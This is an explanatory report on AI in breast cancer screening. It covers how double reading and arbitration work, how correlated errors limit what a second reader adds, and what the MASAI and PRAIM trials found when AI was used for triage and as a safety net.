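# How an AI second reader should behave alongside radiologists in breast screening

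## How double reading works and where an AI can enter it

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, to find cancers early, when treatment works best. In much of Europe, two trained people read every mammogram, a practice called double reading, and a further human review settles the cases on which they disagree. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained on large collections of past mammograms can now replace one of the two readers, check the pair's decisions afterwards, sort the cases beforehand, or give advice during the reading. How such a system should behave depends on which of these jobs it does.

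### From four images to a decision

A woman of 58, for example, attends a screening unit of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which invites women between 50 and 70 every three years. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The first reader looks at these four images, along with any earlier mammograms she has had. NHS readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021).

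The first reader either returns the woman to routine screening or proposes a recall, calling her back for further tests. A second reader then chooses between the same two options. If neither sees anything suspicious, her next invitation comes in three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further human review that makes the final decision. A recalled woman has more imaging and, if that leaves doubt, a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. De Vries, Staff and colleagues analysed 83,265 examinations from north-east Scotland in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023). The service recalled 3,642 women and found 712 cancers.

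Programmes differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. Among the 43 English centres that Cooper and colleagues studied, 23 showed it, 14 hid it, and 6 did some of each. Hiding it takes only a software setting, which displays the word "Entered" in its place. In the Scottish service, the opinion is hidden at first, but the second reader can choose to look it up. European guidance used to recommend hiding it; the version in force when Cooper and colleagues wrote made no recommendation except for research studies. The setting matters because a second reading adds most when it is independent, and Cooper and colleagues found that second readers who could see a colleague's decision to recall were more likely to agree with it.

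Arbitration varies too. Some English centres use a single third reader, but more use a group. In southern Denmark the most experienced screening radiologist decides. This radiologist can see both earlier opinions and may have been the second reader of the same case. In Dutch units, the second reader looks again knowing the first reader's decision, the two readers try to agree, or a third person decides.

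Programmes also differ in which cases they send to arbitration. Some send only those on which the readers disagree, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall, even if both agree. *VAI-B*, a paper on a Swedish platform for testing mammography AI, reports that Swedish programmes do the latter, in what they call a consensus discussion.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) includes data from two London centres with different arbitration rules. One arbitrated only disagreements and sent 3.9% of its cases to arbitration, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall and sent 11.3%. The rule seems to have changed how people read. At least one reader wanted to recall 6.4% of the women without cancer at the first centre and 11.2% at the second, where a further check always followed. After arbitration,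 the recall rates for these women were similar, at 3.6% and 3.4%.

When an AI does one of the two readings and arbitration covers only disagreements, a woman whom both the AI and the radiologist flag is recalled after only one person has looked at her images. If arbitration covers every recall, more people look at the images first.

### Counting what a programme finds and misses

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women, 6 of whom have a cancer that will be found either at this screen or before the next one. It recalls 40 women, of whom 5 have cancer and 35 do not. The sixth woman with cancer is not recalled and finds a lump fourteen months later. All the usual measures of screening can be calculated from these counts.

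| Measure | Meaning | In the imagined group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall | 959 of 994, or 96.5% |
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women whom the programme recalls | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened | 5 per 1,000 |
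| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer | 5 of 40, or 12.5% |
| Interval cancer | A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one | 1 |

The imagined figures are close to real ones. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies from the era of film mammography and estimated that double reading had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 75% and 95% for a single reader.

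Recall rates vary widely between programmes, partly by choice. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, report a Dutch recall rate of 2.33%, with 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women; the Dutch target is to stay below 2.5%. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe four Hungarian sites where double reading recalled around 7% of women and found 13 to 15 cancers per 1,000. Two American studies have put the best recall rate at 7–9% and 12–14% respectively. An AI that flags 5% of cases would therefore seem to flag too many in the Netherlands and too few in some American clinics.

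Sensitivity is hard to compare across studies. Women with a clear result get no further tests, so missed cancers surface only later, and the count depends on how long researchers wait and which cancers they include. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 73.9% for double reading in Danish women followed for up to two years. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round, and their human readers had a sensitivity of 48.0%. Because the studies counted missed cancers differently, the gap between these figures is very weak evidence of which readers were better.

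Not every interval cancer results from a mistake. Some grow quickly between screens, and others are not visible on the mammogram. Ng and colleagues cite rates of 0.7 to 4.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women across countries, and an estimate that about 22% of later cancers are visible, in hindsight, on earlier mammograms. A better reader, human or AI, could hope to catch mainly those visible cancers.

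### Scores, marks and the threshold

A mammography AI takes in the images and returns scores and boxes that mark suspicious regions. The Google system that Warren and colleagues tested has three parts. One analyses the four images together, another draws boxes on each image, and the last combines their results and scores each box. The highest box score is the score for the whole case. If it is above a chosen threshold, the AI flags the case, and reviewers see the boxes that passed the threshold but no scores.

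Transpara, a commercial product used in many of the European studies, works similarly but can display its scores. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes how Transpara scores each region from 1 to 100 and each case from 1 to 10, with any region at 60 or above raising the case score to 10. These scores rank cases by suspicion and do not give the percentage chance of cancer. Of the 1,223 German women whose mammograms scored 10, 102 had cancer, or about one in twelve.

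The software also has less information than a radiologist does. Google's system did not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. It also had to exclude 8.7% of women because they had implants, had more or fewer than four images, or needed images retaken. Two people would still have to read those cases.

Choosing the AI's threshold means trading missed cancers against false alarms. Elhakim and colleagues ran Transpara on 257,671 Danish mammograms and tried two thresholds on its ten-point case score, neither of which matched the human first reader on both sensitivity and false alarms. At 9.57, the AI flagged 4.0% of mammograms and caught 63.7% of the cancers, the same share as the first reader. At 9.71, it flagged 2.7% and matched the first reader on false alarms, but its sensitivity fell to about 59%. The higher threshold missed 104 more cancers and produced well over 3,000 fewer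 flags.

Human readers face the same trade-off. Van der Waal and colleagues had 21 Dutch radiologists rate their suspicion of each case on a sliding scale during ordinary work, then calculated the effect of changing the threshold for marking a case as abnormal. If the radiologists marked ten more women per 1,000 as abnormal, they would find 0.29 more cancers; if they marked ten fewer, they would find 0.65 fewer. The gain shrinks as more women are marked, and the Dutch readers were already working close to the point where it starts to level off.

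The threshold at which an AI flags a case matters as much as its overall accuracy. The Hungarian sites began with a threshold that flagged 11% of cases for an extra look, then tightened it to flag 7.4% because the staff could not keep up. Ng and colleagues later calculated that an even stricter threshold would have flagged 2.9% of cases and still caught 10 of the 11 extra cancers found in that phase. Eleven cancers is a small number to base a policy on, but the result suggests that many of the flags added very little to detection.

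There is no agreed way to choose the threshold. Some studies use the manufacturer's default. For the London study, Google tuned the threshold separately for each centre, using 10,000 of that centre's past cases. That seems the sounder approach, because the two centres' readers behaved so differently before arbitration.

### Four jobs for the AI

The AI can replace one of the two human readers. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed thirteen studies covering about a million screens and found this the most common arrangement, usually with a human arbiter for cases on which the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. The radiologist reads without seeing the AI's output, but the arbiters do see it. In the London study, they had the AI's boxes on the images and the human reader's decision on paper, so they knew which opinion came from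 the AI. A cruder version skips arbitration and recalls any woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flags.

When the AI is an extra reader, two people read as before, and the AI can only add cases for review. In Hungary, it was used after double reading had ended in a decision not to recall. If the AI flagged such a case, another radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious regions marked. Lehnen and colleagues instead ran the AI alongside the two German readers and sent its top-scoring cases to the same consensus conference as the cases the readers referred. The readers could not see the AI's results while they read, but everyone at the conference could. Using AI this way adds reading time, in the hope of finding cancers that both readers missed.

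In *triage*, the AI scores each case before anyone looks at it, and the score determines how many people read it. The most cautious version gives low-scoring cases one reader and high-scoring cases two. Bolder versions, which researchers have so far mostly simulated on past data, clear the lowest-scoring cases without a human reading, and some also recall the highest-scoring women automatically. A programme can hide the AI's scores and marks from radiologists, but a radiologist who knows that a batch contains only low-scoring cases still knows how the AI rated them before opening the first image.

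*Decision support.* The AI has no vote. Radiologists can see its marks, and sometimes its scores, while they read, and they decide how much weight to give them. In a Spanish study in Sossavi and colleagues' review, both radiologists could see the same marks, so their readings, which used to be separate, now shared an influence. Of the four jobs, this one shows radiologists the AI's opinion earliest, often before they have formed their own.

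Programmes can combine these jobs. MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, used AI for triage and then showed the AI's marks to the readers of the higher-scoring cases.

### Why programmes want the help

Double reading takes a lot of labour. Screening a thousand women requires two thousand readings, plus arbitration, and nearly all of those readings end in "normal". The people who do them are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put Britain's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, up from 29% a year earlier. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if current trends continue. Breast radiology is among the specialties where it forecasts high retirements, at 22%.

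These figures cover all of radiology, and radiographers do some of the screening work in Britain, so they are only a rough guide to the pressure on mammogram reading. The census also gives some reason for caution about AI as a remedy. More than half of British radiology departments use AI to help interpret some type of image, and nearly three-quarters of those departments told the college that it had made no difference to their workload.

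Other countries face the shortage too. Denmark's health authority has recommended replacing the first reader with AI if it proves efficient. Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* that new Italian national guidelines suggest using AI to choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two. The head of the Italian screening group welcomed this as a way to stretch a small workforce. The guidelines also advise against replacing the second reader with AI.

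The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, are more conservative. They suggest adding AI support to double reading and suggest against using a single reader with AI support. They rate the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low, which helps explain how the Italians could go further.

Most of this does not apply in the United States, where a single radiologist reads most mammograms. There is no second reader for an AI to replace and no routine arbitration to resolve disagreements. An AI that marks the images is advising the only person who will look at them.

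## Why a second reading helps only when its errors differ from the first

A second reader, human or AI, can find extra cancers only among those the first reader missed. How many it finds depends on its skill and on how often the two readers miss the same cancers. In screening programmes that overlap is large, which limits what double reading can achieve.

### The chance that both readers miss a cancer

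Take all the screened women who have cancer, and for each cancer write 1 if a reader misses it and 0 if the reader catches it. The first reader's average is q₁, the miss rate, and the second reader's is q₂. If the two readers' misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same cancer is q₁·q₂. If they tend to miss the same cancers, the chance is higher by an amount that statisticians call the covariance. The covariance is the correlation between the misses, φ, multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability q and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)). So:

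P(both miss) = q₁·q₂ + φ·√(q₁(1−q₁)·q₂(1−q₂))

Suppose each reader misses a quarter of cancers and arbitration upholds every correct flag. When φ is 0, both miss 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, and the pair catches 93.75%. When φ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.1875, so both miss 15.6% and the pair catches 84.4%. When φ is 1, as when the second reader always follows the first, they miss the same cancers and the pair catches 75%, the same as one reader alone.

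In principle, φ can also be negative. With these miss rates, a φ of −1/3 would mean that each reader caught every cancer the other missed. Training an AI on the cancers that radiologists tend to overlook is based on this idea.

### Independent readers disagree more

The same formula works for false alarms, where q is now the share of women without cancer whom a reader flags. Two readers whose false alarms are unrelated will often disagree, which sends more cases to arbitration. At a Dublin screening centre, consensus meetings cleared 60% of the women on whom two readers disagreed, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* The table applies that percentage to 1,000 women without cancer, assuming that each reader flags 5% of them and that the programme recalls a woman without arbitration when both readers flag her.

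| φ | Both readers flag | Only one reader flags | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95 | 40.5 |
| 0.5 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 45.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Readers whose errors are independent give arbiters twice as much work as readers whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.5, but fewer healthy women come back for tests. This is because arbiters review only the cases on which readers disagree, so they can't overturn a false alarm that both readers share.

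English data show the same effect. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed data from 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the final recall rate to 4.08%. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would therefore have increased recalls, but double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls than the first reader alone would have made.

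### Two reasons why readers make the same mistakes

Readers can miss the same cancers without communicating, because some cancers are hard for everyone. A tumour may be faint, or dense tissue may hide it. Suppose four in five cancers are easy and the rest are hard, and each reader misses 10% of the easy ones and 85% of the hard ones. Each reader then misses 25% overall, as in the earlier example. Two such readers working separately would both miss 15.25% of all cancers, which gives a φ of 0.48.

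The other cause of shared errors is that knowing what the first reader decided can influence the second. Hiding the first reader's decision removes that influence, but both readers can still miss a tumour because it is faint.

Shared difficulty seems to account for most of the overlap between two readers' misses. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) followed 54,808 women in the Copenhagen region, where two radiologists coded each mammogram independently. Of 578 cancers found at screening or within the next two years, the first reader missed 199 and the second missed 222. If those misses had been unrelated, both readers would have missed about 76 of the same cancers. The published counts show that both missed between 144 and 153, which puts the correlation between their misses (φ) at 0.51 to 0.57.

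Data from a Dutch region can test this, because the region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged and hid each reader's opinion from the other. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counted 616 cancers found by the first reader and another 82 found only by the second. The second reader caught about a third of the cancers that the first had missed. An equally skilled reader whose misses were unrelated to the first reader's would have caught about 71% of them.

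### What a second person adds

These overlaps explain why the benefit of double reading is modest. In the worked example, adding a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 25% if the two readers' misses are unrelated, and by 12.5% if φ is 0.5. The second reader's actual contribution was 13% in the Dutch region and about 10% in both the Danish and the English data. A Spanish analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, reported 8%, or 148 cancers instead of 137.

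The extra cancers tend to be less threatening. In the English data they were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some might never have harmed the woman. The Dutch second readers also raised 530 false alarms while finding 82 cancers. That is more than six false alarms per cancer, compared with fewer than four for the first readers.

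The second reader's skill matters as well as their independence. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, another Dutch study, eight radiologists read in changing pairs. Two of them were breast specialists, and they made 25 of the 37 discoveries that came only from a second reader.

### What happens when the second reader can see the first opinion

The best evidence on how the first reader's opinion influences the second reader comes from Cooper and colleagues' study of 1.1 million English women. Among women at their first screen whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled 74.7% if the first opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Among those the first reader had not recalled, the second reader recalled about 2.3% either way. This may be because first readers clear about 95% of cases, so second readers learn much less from an all-clear than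 from a recall.

The copied recalls skipped arbitration, because most of these centres arbitrated only disagreements. Where second readers could see the first reader's opinion, 20.6% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 22.1% where they could not. Sensitivity was practically the same, at 82.6% and 82.4%. The counts imply that hiding the opinion lowered φ for false alarms from about 0.62 to 0.56. For misses, φ was about 0.73 with the opinion visible and 0.72 with it hidden. The figures for misses are somewhat too high, because they treat every interval cancer as one that both readers missed, but their similarity suggests that hiding the opinion did little to make the readers miss different cancers.

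The study was observational, and differences between centres may explain its results. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader could not see their opinion, even though the second reader had not yet made a decision that could influence them. However, in the six centres that used both settings, the final recall rate was also lower when the first reader's opinion was hidden.

In an earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues describe, hiding opinions had a much larger effect on cancer detection. Sensitivity was 83.1% with opinions hidden and 75.5% with them visible, with 1.5 and 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 screens respectively. That programme had no arbitration, so a second reader who disagreed with a colleague's all-clear sent the woman straight to hospital, which may have made some readers hesitate. In England, a reader with a doubt only sends the case to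 arbitration. When the Dutch researchers later had a third reader settle disagreements, the sensitivity gap narrowed to 76% against 72.7%. Hiding opinions therefore probably matters most for false alarms in programmes that arbitrate and for missed cancers in those that don't.

### How far AI and human misses overlap

An AI second reader could do better than a human one if it missed different cancers than radiologists do. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Of the 269 cancers the screening found, 19 were found only because the AI had flagged them, and 23 only because a radiologist had. The AI and the radiologists seem to differ usefully in which cancers they miss, though the count leaves out any that all three missed.

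Following women for longer fills that gap. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) ran an AI on old mammograms from a Turkish programme that used double reading. The radiologists had found 68 of 105 cancers, and the AI flagged 57 of those. It also flagged 19 of the 37 that the radiologists had not found. The AI and the radiologists both missed 18 cancers, compared with about 10 if their misses had been unrelated, and φ is about 0.35. This is lower than the figure for two Danish radiologists, but the sample is small, the researchers chose the AI's threshold on the same mammograms, and they could retrieve less than a quarter of the programme's archive.

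Other studies also find that cancers hard for people are often hard for AI. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on 729 cancers in Australia in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*. Two radiologists had missed about a quarter of these cancers at an earlier screen, although experts could see them in hindsight. The models caught 83% and 80% of the missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those that screening had found on time. They also did worse on cancers whose position two experts marked differently. The drop is modest, but all the missed cancers in this study were visible. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* also included cancers that were not visible, and AI located 0% to 50% of those, depending on the type, compared with 35% to 68% of the visible ones.

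The type of cancer makes a difference too. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Korean study in which an AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. Radiologists had also missed about a third of those. Healthcare in Europe's *Reliability of mammography analysis* gives the AI's miss rates by type:

- 17.2% for luminal cancers, which usually grow in response to hormones and are the most common kind;
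- 14.5% for triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that doctors test for;
- 9% for HER2-positive cancers, which often come with calcium deposits that show up clearly on a mammogram.

The cancers that the AI missed were more often small, low-grade and in dense breasts. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed.

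The extra cancers that a second human reader finds also tend to be small and low-grade. Replacing that reader with an AI may therefore change which cancers a programme finds, even if the total stays the same. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) simulated such a replacement on 249,402 Danish mammograms. With an AI in place of one reader, screening caught more of the interval cancers and fewer of the cancers that the two radiologists had originally found. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI because the radiologists had, by definition, found all of the cancers in the second group. The exchange could still be worthwhile, because interval cancers tend to be more aggressive.

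False alarms overlap much less than misses do. Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*, describes 3,183 examinations in California using tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The AI and the radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of the examinations, but both did so on only 71, which implies a correlation (φ) of about 0.14. The AI's false alarms were most often harmless calcium deposits, while the radiologists' were most often masses.

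With so little overlap, an AI can send far more cases to arbitration than a human second reader does. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated an AI as second reader on 275,900 British and Hungarian cases, and the share going to arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. In the Danish simulation it rose by only about one percentage point. The Danish researchers set the AI's threshold to match the first reader's rate of false alarms, and their human readers worked without seeing each other's opinions. The British and Hungarian second readers could see the first reader's opinion, which probably made them disagree with it less often.

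### One AI advising every reader

In all of these comparisons, the radiologists read without seeing the AI's opinion. If both readers see the AI's marks, the AI can influence both, and hiding their opinions from each other no longer keeps their judgements separate.

Suppose that two radiologists and an AI each miss a quarter of cancers, and that the correlation between any two readers' misses (φ) is 0.5. Each radiologist then adopts the AI's answer on a random half of the cases and judges the rest alone. Each still misses a quarter of cancers, but on a quarter of the cases both have adopted the AI's answer, so they are either both right or both wrong. This raises φ between the radiologists to 0.625, and the share of cancers that at least one of them catches falls from 84.4% to 82.0%. A manager who checked each radiologist's miss rate separately would not detect this loss.

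Good advice can make up for this. If the AI's advice cut each radiologist's miss rate from 25% to about 22%, the pair would again detect 84.4% of cancers, even with the higher φ. However, the second reading would catch 29% of the first reader's misses, down from 37.5%.

An AI also influences readers on a new scale. Cooper and colleagues' data came from 418 first readers, and each opinion could sway only the one colleague who read that case next. Readers tend to overlook different kinds of cancer, so a cancer of the kind one reader often misses may well go next to someone who is good at spotting it. A single AI's output goes to every reader, so if it tends to miss small luminal cancers in dense breasts, they are left unmarked for both readers at every centre that uses it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, then makes the whole programme prone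 to missing those cancers.

The English evidence supports only part of this argument, because second readers there copied the first reader's recalls but not the all-clears. It therefore gives more reason to worry about shared false alarms than shared misses, although shared misses are more serious. Common advice on using the software could encourage both. In the RSNA article, Sung Eun Song, who led the Korean study, recommends that radiologists look at the AI's output first and then carefully re-examine the areas where it is weak. That is sensible for a radiologist working alone, but two readers who both follow it will start every case from the same set of marks.

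## Using the AI's score to decide how many radiologists read

Triage by AI score is meant to avoid the second readings least likely to find a cancer. The strongest test of this idea so far is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. Its radiologists also saw the AI's score before they read, so the trial tested the combined effect of triage and showing them the score.

### How MASAI sorted the cases

The trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) ran at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined to take part, and a computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to one of two arms. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI arm, Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, which determined how many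 radiologists read it.

| AI score | Who read the case | What the AI showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One radiologist | Score only |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One radiologist | Score, then marks |
| 10 (high) | Two radiologists | Score, then marks |
| Above 9.8 ("10H") | Two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong | Score with a special flag, then marks |

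The score appeared both in the list of cases and next to the images. The marks, each with its own score, stayed hidden at first, and the radiologists had instructions to switch them on at the end of their reading. Until then, they knew how suspicious the AI rated a case, but not which part of the breast had raised the score. The AI could not recall anyone on its own, and radiologists could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

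About 92% of the women in the AI arm had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two. Another 7.2% got an AI score of 10 and had two radiologists read their scans. The rest got no score, mostly because the software failed, and had standard double reading.

The radiologists were instructed to recall women with the highest score, 10H, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in that group.

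Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a reading session to decide which arm to read for. This stopped those who liked the AI from doing most of the AI readings. But it also meant the same people read for both arms, so anything they learned from the AI could have affected their control readings.

### What the trial found

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
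| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI arm found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

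*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the interval cancer rate after two years of follow-up. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the control arm's. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The Lancet's press release, republished as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI.

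The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity rises with every extra cancer that screening finds, whether or not finding it early helps the woman. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but that arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers in the two years afterwards. If most of the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have been found.

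Many of these cancers appear to have been worth finding. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and each arm had just three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the form least likely to become dangerous. The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively, without claiming that AI caused them.

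The benefit also seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, in which the AI arm found about 20% more cancers. The final figure was 29%, so the increase among the last quarter of women must have been roughly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it more as they learned the results of their recalls. Chance could also explain the change. If trust was the reason, the AI's effect could continue to grow or shrink in routine use.

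### What MASAI cannot separate

The AI arm differed from ordinary double reading in four ways. Most cases had only one radiologist, the radiologists knew the AI's score, they could see its marks, and they were told to recall the cases with the highest scores. The trial measured the combined effect of these differences.

Taking away a second radiologist does not in itself find cancers, so the gain must have come from the scores, the marks, the recall instruction, or some change in how people read, such as better concentration with a lighter workload. The published results do not show which of these was responsible.

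They also do not show whether the radiologists' own judgement changed. A mark might have pointed to a tumour that a radiologist had missed, or a radiologist who saw a score of 10 might have searched harder and found the tumour without the mark. Either would count as one extra cancer detected, but they would lead to different habits, which matter when the AI gives a cancer a score of 3.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". If radiologists know that cancer is rare among low-score cases and common among high-score ones, they should raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second.

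The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, is now testing whether that happened. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is running the same AI on the control arm's mammograms to compare women with similar scores in both arms. This could separate some of the effects. Two radiologists read the cases that scored 10 in both arms, so any gain in those cases would have to come from the AI's information or the recall instruction. Cases that scored 1–7 had no marks, so a difference in those cases would reflect the missing second reader and the radiologist's knowledge of the score. The comparison still can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks.

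### A "normal" label and a safety net

PRAIM, a German study, used AI more sparingly, with two radiologists still reading every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes 463,094 women screened at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's AI software. The other women analysed formed the control group.

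The software labels the least suspicious cases, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list and leaves the rest unlabeled. An alert called the "safety net" appears only if the radiologist clears a case whose score is in roughly the top 1.5%. The alert shows the suspicious region, and the radiologist can then keep or change the decision. For the 40% or so of cases between these two groups, the software offers no prediction, which is a form of deferral.

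Vara uses different models for the two features because the one behind the label must miss very few cancers, while the one behind the alert must raise few false alarms.

This design lets radiologists judge the most suspicious cases before they see the AI's warning. But they still have a hint, because a missing label means the AI did not classify the case as normal. Across the whole study, radiologists found cancer in about one in 70 unlabelled cases and one in 5,800 labelled ones.

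In the AI group, 3,959 cases scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already marked 1,726 of them as suspicious, so they saw alerts only for the other 2,233. They changed their decision in 1,077 of those cases (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group as a whole.

Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be a slight overestimate, because another radiologist also read each case and could have caught some of them. It is also unclear how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. The researchers planned to find out by following the women for two to three years.

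After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The 204 cancers found after an alert come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alert alone could account for most of the gain. This suggests that AI can raise detection by warning radiologists after they have decided, without showing them a suspicious score in advance.

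More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were invasive.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM's results are less reliable than MASAI's because the radiologists decided, case by case, whether to use the AI software, and they could see its "normal" label before choosing. Some used the AI software to read all the cases labelled normal, which it listed separately, and then switched to their usual program for the rest.

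They had practical reasons for this. For part of the study, only the usual programs could enlarge all four images at once, which helps with suspicious cases. Sharing annotations at a consensus conference was also easier when everyone used the same program. As a result, 59.4% of cases in the AI group had the label, compared with 53.3% in the control group, which left more of the likely cancers in the control group.

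Eisemann and colleagues therefore had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted the cases so that the groups matched on which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal. Before weighting, the cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000. Weighting more than doubled the gap in detection and removed the extra recalls in the AI group.

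The researchers also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found almost no difference, as they should if the method works. But weighting corrects only for the influences it includes. For example, if a radiologist noticed something odd in a labelled case and opened it in the usual program for a closer look, a cancer could move from the AI group to the control group. Vara employs some of the researchers.

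### Reading a pile with almost no cancer

In both studies, radiologists knew when the AI had rated a case as low risk, and in PRAIM they could read such cases one after another. Cancer is so rare among these cases that a radiologist who read 5,000 of PRAIM's low-risk cases a year, and nothing else, would find a cancer about once every 14 months.

People searching for a target tend to miss it more often when it is rare. *The message matters*, a paper on computer-aided detection, cites ten laboratory studies that found this.

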